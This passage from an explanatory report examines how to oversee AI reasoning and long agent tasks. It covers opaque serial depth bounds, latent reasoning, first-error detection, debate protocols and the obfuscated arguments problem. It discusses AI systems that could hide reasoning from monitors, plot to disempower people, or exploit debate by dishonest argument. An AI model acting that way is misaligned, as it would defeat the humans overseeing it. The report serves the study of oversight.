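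Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, and the network's own design is one such circuit. The calculation follows the longest path through it. Adding up *n* numbers in pairs takes log₂ *n* levels, rounded up. Take a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
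|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | One multiplication, one activation function | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | One multiplication, two levels of addition, one activation function | 4 |
| Output | One multiplication, two levels of addition | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

The same method gives these bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
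| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

Doubling the text length adds only 20 to the largest model's bound. An automatic calculator gives bounds about 28% higher because it misses some ways to merge operations, but it takes seconds instead of hours.

A bound of 11,662 doesn't mean Gemma can perform 11,662 reasoning steps in one pass. Much of the depth comes from adding up long lists of products, so a single look-up probably uses many levels.

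The result also depends heavily on which points count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given point, or whether developers trained the model mainly to imitate human text there, but both tests require judgment.

Sheffield and colleagues replaced this judgment with a rule about how developers built the model. A point counts as a readable bottleneck if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code, and developers have not since added new kinds of output or retrained the model to treat the text as some other kind of data. The rule doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the result, so developers can calculate a model's depth before they train it.

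They also allow each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, which lowers the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. The model is the same in both cases, so the number means little by itself. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated the same way.

### Slow growth, and designs that would end it

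For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, Sheffield and colleagues' depth is roughly

*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. An 80-layer model with vectors of 4,096 numbers and a million-token text has a depth of about 6,800. Doubling the number of layers doubles this, while doubling the size of the vectors adds less than 5%. This is why depth closely tracks the number of layers in open models.

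Depth has grown slowly in recent years, and no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Developers have mostly added serial computation by having models write more. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, Sheffield and colleagues' estimates imply that depth will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

Latent reasoning would break this trend. A model that fed its final vector back into its first layer 1,000 times, without turning it into text, would have 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. At 22% growth a year, ordinary transformers would need roughly 35 years to become that much deeper. The full-bandwidth transformer, published by Wang and colleagues in 2026, passes such vectors along while it writes text. People can still read the text, but the reasoning doesn't have to go through it, so depth can grow with every token.

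The measure can also be misleadingly high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has an unusually high depth because each layer repeatedly rescales a table of just 16 numbers, using no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition, since such a small operation can't do any dangerous reasoning.

### How much fits into a shallow pass

The main problem with the argument is that models can now do a lot in few dependent steps. Better training probably explains more of GPT-6 Astra's improvement at answering immediately than extra depth does. So even if a developer kept depth constant, its models could still write down less and less of the reasoning that matters.

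Sheffield and colleagues argue that the most worrying tasks, such as plotting to disempower people, probably take many dependent steps, because a model has to develop a particular strategy and revise it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve a standard mathematical version of planning. But that result applies to arbitrarily large problems, and a model that has learned a suitable method may need only a few steps to make a particular plan.

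The premise that the text means what it seems to mean is also uncertain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues support it with 2025 experiments by Emmons and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues, in which models that needed written reasoning to do a task struggled to hide what they were doing. But models sometimes reach correct answers after written steps that contain errors, so the text can't be a complete account of how they got there. The UK AI Security Institute found overall in 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

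Low depth doesn't settle this question. Under Sheffield and colleagues' definition, a model's depth stays the same if its written reasoning becomes garbled during training, or if it learns to do in one pass several steps it used to write out. They therefore want companies to report depth alongside direct tests of monitoring and of what models can do without writing out their reasoning. A low bound on depth rules out very long hidden chains of reasoning, but a model could still do harm with a short one.

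### Finding the first error

Even if the record is readable, someone has to find the mistakes in it. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 records of agents using tools to search the web, answer questions and serve customers. Two human experts labelled each record independently, marking every step as correct, neutral or wrong, and they agreed on 89.1% of the 8,509 steps. Once an agent made a mistake, every later step that depended on it also counted as wrong until the agent corrected it.

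Fan and colleagues then asked 20 models to label the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning enabled, matched the experts on 81.6% of steps but correctly identified the first error in only 65.8% of records. The second figure includes error-free records in which the model correctly found no error. Recognising that a run has gone wrong is apparently easier than finding the first error.

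The two judge models that Fan and colleagues analysed in detail also labelled too many steps as correct, which is the more dangerous error for an overseer. Even an accurate count of correct steps can mislead. Qwen3 4B had the lowest success rate of the five agents but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often gave up before it could make more mistakes.

These records are short, averaging between about 3 and 16 steps depending on the task and whether the agent succeeded. Much longer records could be far harder to judge. Suppose a record contains a single error at a random step, and a judge recognises it 80% of the time but also flags 1% of correct steps. In a 10-step record, the first step the judge flags is the real error 76% of the time. In a 1,000-step record, this falls to 8%, because a false alarm usually comes first.

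### Whether long failures are systematic

Overseers can catch failures that vary between runs by repeating a task and comparing the results, but this won't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model's error is bias, which stays the same across attempts, and how much is variance, which changes. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

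Software tests either pass or fail. If a model passes a test with probability *q*, its average squared error is 1 − *q*. Of this, (1 − *q*)² is bias and *q*(1 − *q*) is variance, so error-incoherence, the share from variance, is *q*. Over a set of equally weighted tests, it is the chance that a new attempt would pass a test picked at random from earlier failures.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were substantially more incoherent than shorter ones but about equally accurate. Length may not be the cause, since a model may continue for longer when its reasoning is already confused.

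Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions but, if anything, more incoherent on the hardest ones. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. Agents in the real world often can't average answers this way because they can't return to the starting point and try again.

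The results suggest that many failures on long tasks will look more like accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets, and they warn that consistent errors could dominate if developers train models towards the wrong objective. The measure is also based on outcomes, not aims, so an agent that pursued one wrong goal in a different way each time could count as incoherent.

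### Checking one disputed step

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is a way to judge work that is too long for a person to check. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a judge with much less time or ability decides which is right.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a version of debate for long computations. In a shell game with a million swaps, model A would write down the ball's position after every swap, and model B would name one line it believes is wrong. The judge would check only whether that line follows from the previous line and the swap. If A's final answer is wrong, at least one line must fail this test, and B can find it by following the game. If A made no mistakes, any line B names will pass.

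For a computation of *T* steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest model needs to do work roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, while the number of human judgments stays constant. The honest model wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. This protocol requires separate copies of the models that the judge can question independently. Without separate copies, one model can state the computation's intermediate result at the halfway point, the other can choose which half to dispute, and they can repeat this until one step remains. For a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds.

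The guarantee requires models that can write an argument a person could in principle check in full, and that can accurately predict how people would judge each step. An honest B also has to find a step that is wrong in itself, not one that correctly continues from an earlier mistake. The first-error results suggest that current models can't do this reliably, although a trained debater might do better than a model that labels a record once.

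Human judgments are also uncertain, and small errors in the models' predictions of them can add up. Suppose that changing the probability of every judgment by up to a small amount changes the final probability by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgments needed then grows with *K*². The protocol saves human effort only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps, but in the worst case *K* grows in proportion to the number of steps. The constants in the published protocol are also impractical, requiring millions of samples of one judgment even when *K* = 1.

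### When neither side can find the flaw

Writing out every step can take too much computation, so some forms of debate let A divide a claim into smaller claims and expand only the disputed ones. A dishonest A can exploit this. Suppose A says a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both models that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take too long. A splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range is empty. B knows one claim is false, but not which one.

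This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses it by letting B express uncertainty as a probability for each claim. A must then pick one claim and say whether B's estimate is too high or too low. A and B repeat this with smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. A gains only by correctly predicting the direction of B's error. In the example, B can give each range a 90% chance of being empty. A doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't reliably gain.

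Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that B can hold down a dishonest A's average reward using computation comparable to A's, as long as A makes only a few claims per round. An honest A can win if it knows the answers to its own claims and its argument is stable, meaning that if each claim has at most a small chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance *ρε*. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most of them do has a *ρ* of 4, however many studies there are.

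A chain in which every step must be right is the least stable kind of argument, because *ρ* equals the number of claims in each round. Repeatedly splitting a million-step chain in half takes about 20 rounds with *ρ* = 2. The proof then guarantees an honest A an average reward of only about one two-millionth of what is at stake in the last round. B's computation grows with the inverse square of the precision needed to detect such a small advantage, so checking every step would take less computation.

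Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, raised a related concern in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She read the original stability condition as excluding any argument that depends on every step being right. A correction in July 2026 changed the condition after three of the paper's authors found an error in the main theorem. The new condition allows such arguments, but the method does not reduce the work they require.

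Prover-estimator debate is better suited to conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that enough independent evidence makes an argument stable, using the same majority-vote idea as von Neumann's circuits. They don't establish how often such evidence exists in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with this protocol on long reasoning tasks and report misaligned incentives, despite carefully matching the rewards to the theory.

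Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether two models will be equally capable and whether one will have an incentive to be honest. They show how a single model can prove its work to a judge who spot-checks it, provided that a small share of wrong answers wouldn't change the result. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, 459 random checks have at least a 99% chance of finding one. But a single wrong answer can often change the result of a long chain of dependent steps. If one answer in a million is wrong, 459 checks have only about a 0.05% chance of finding it.

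### How reliable unsupervised work has to be

The strongest models have a 50% time horizon of about a working week. Whether people can safely give them a week's work without supervision depends on how the harm from an undetected failure compares with the value of a success. If a success is worth *V* and an undetected failure does harm *H*, delegating a task breaks even, ignoring running costs, when the success rate is *H*/(*V* + *H*). A 50% success rate is therefore enough only if *H* is no greater than *V*.

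This table shows how the acceptable task length would shrink for an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success, assuming that its chance of failure per hour of human work is constant:

| Cost of a failure compared with the value of a success | Success rate needed | Longest suitable task |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 40 hours |
| 4 times | 80% | 13 hours |
| 99 times | 99% | 35 minutes |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 3.5 minutes |

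METR's measurements don't fit a constant hazard well, so the lower rows are rough guesses, and the true lengths may be even shorter. Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so an agent's record on similar work is a better guide than its overall horizon.

Supervision can make a 50% success rate useful. Suppose a check never rejects good work and catches 95% of failures. Half of all attempts succeed, and another 2.5% are failures that pass the check, so about 95% of accepted results are good. If the check catches only two thirds of failures, 75% of accepted results are good. For 99% of accepted results to be good, the check has to catch about 99% of failures.

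A 50% horizon can therefore be a reasonable guide for formal proofs, where a computer rejects bad attempts and a failure only means having to try again. It is a poor guide when the agent can do harm before anyone checks its work. As Fan and colleagues point out, agents can send mistaken emails or delete essential files, and rejecting the final result doesn't undo that.
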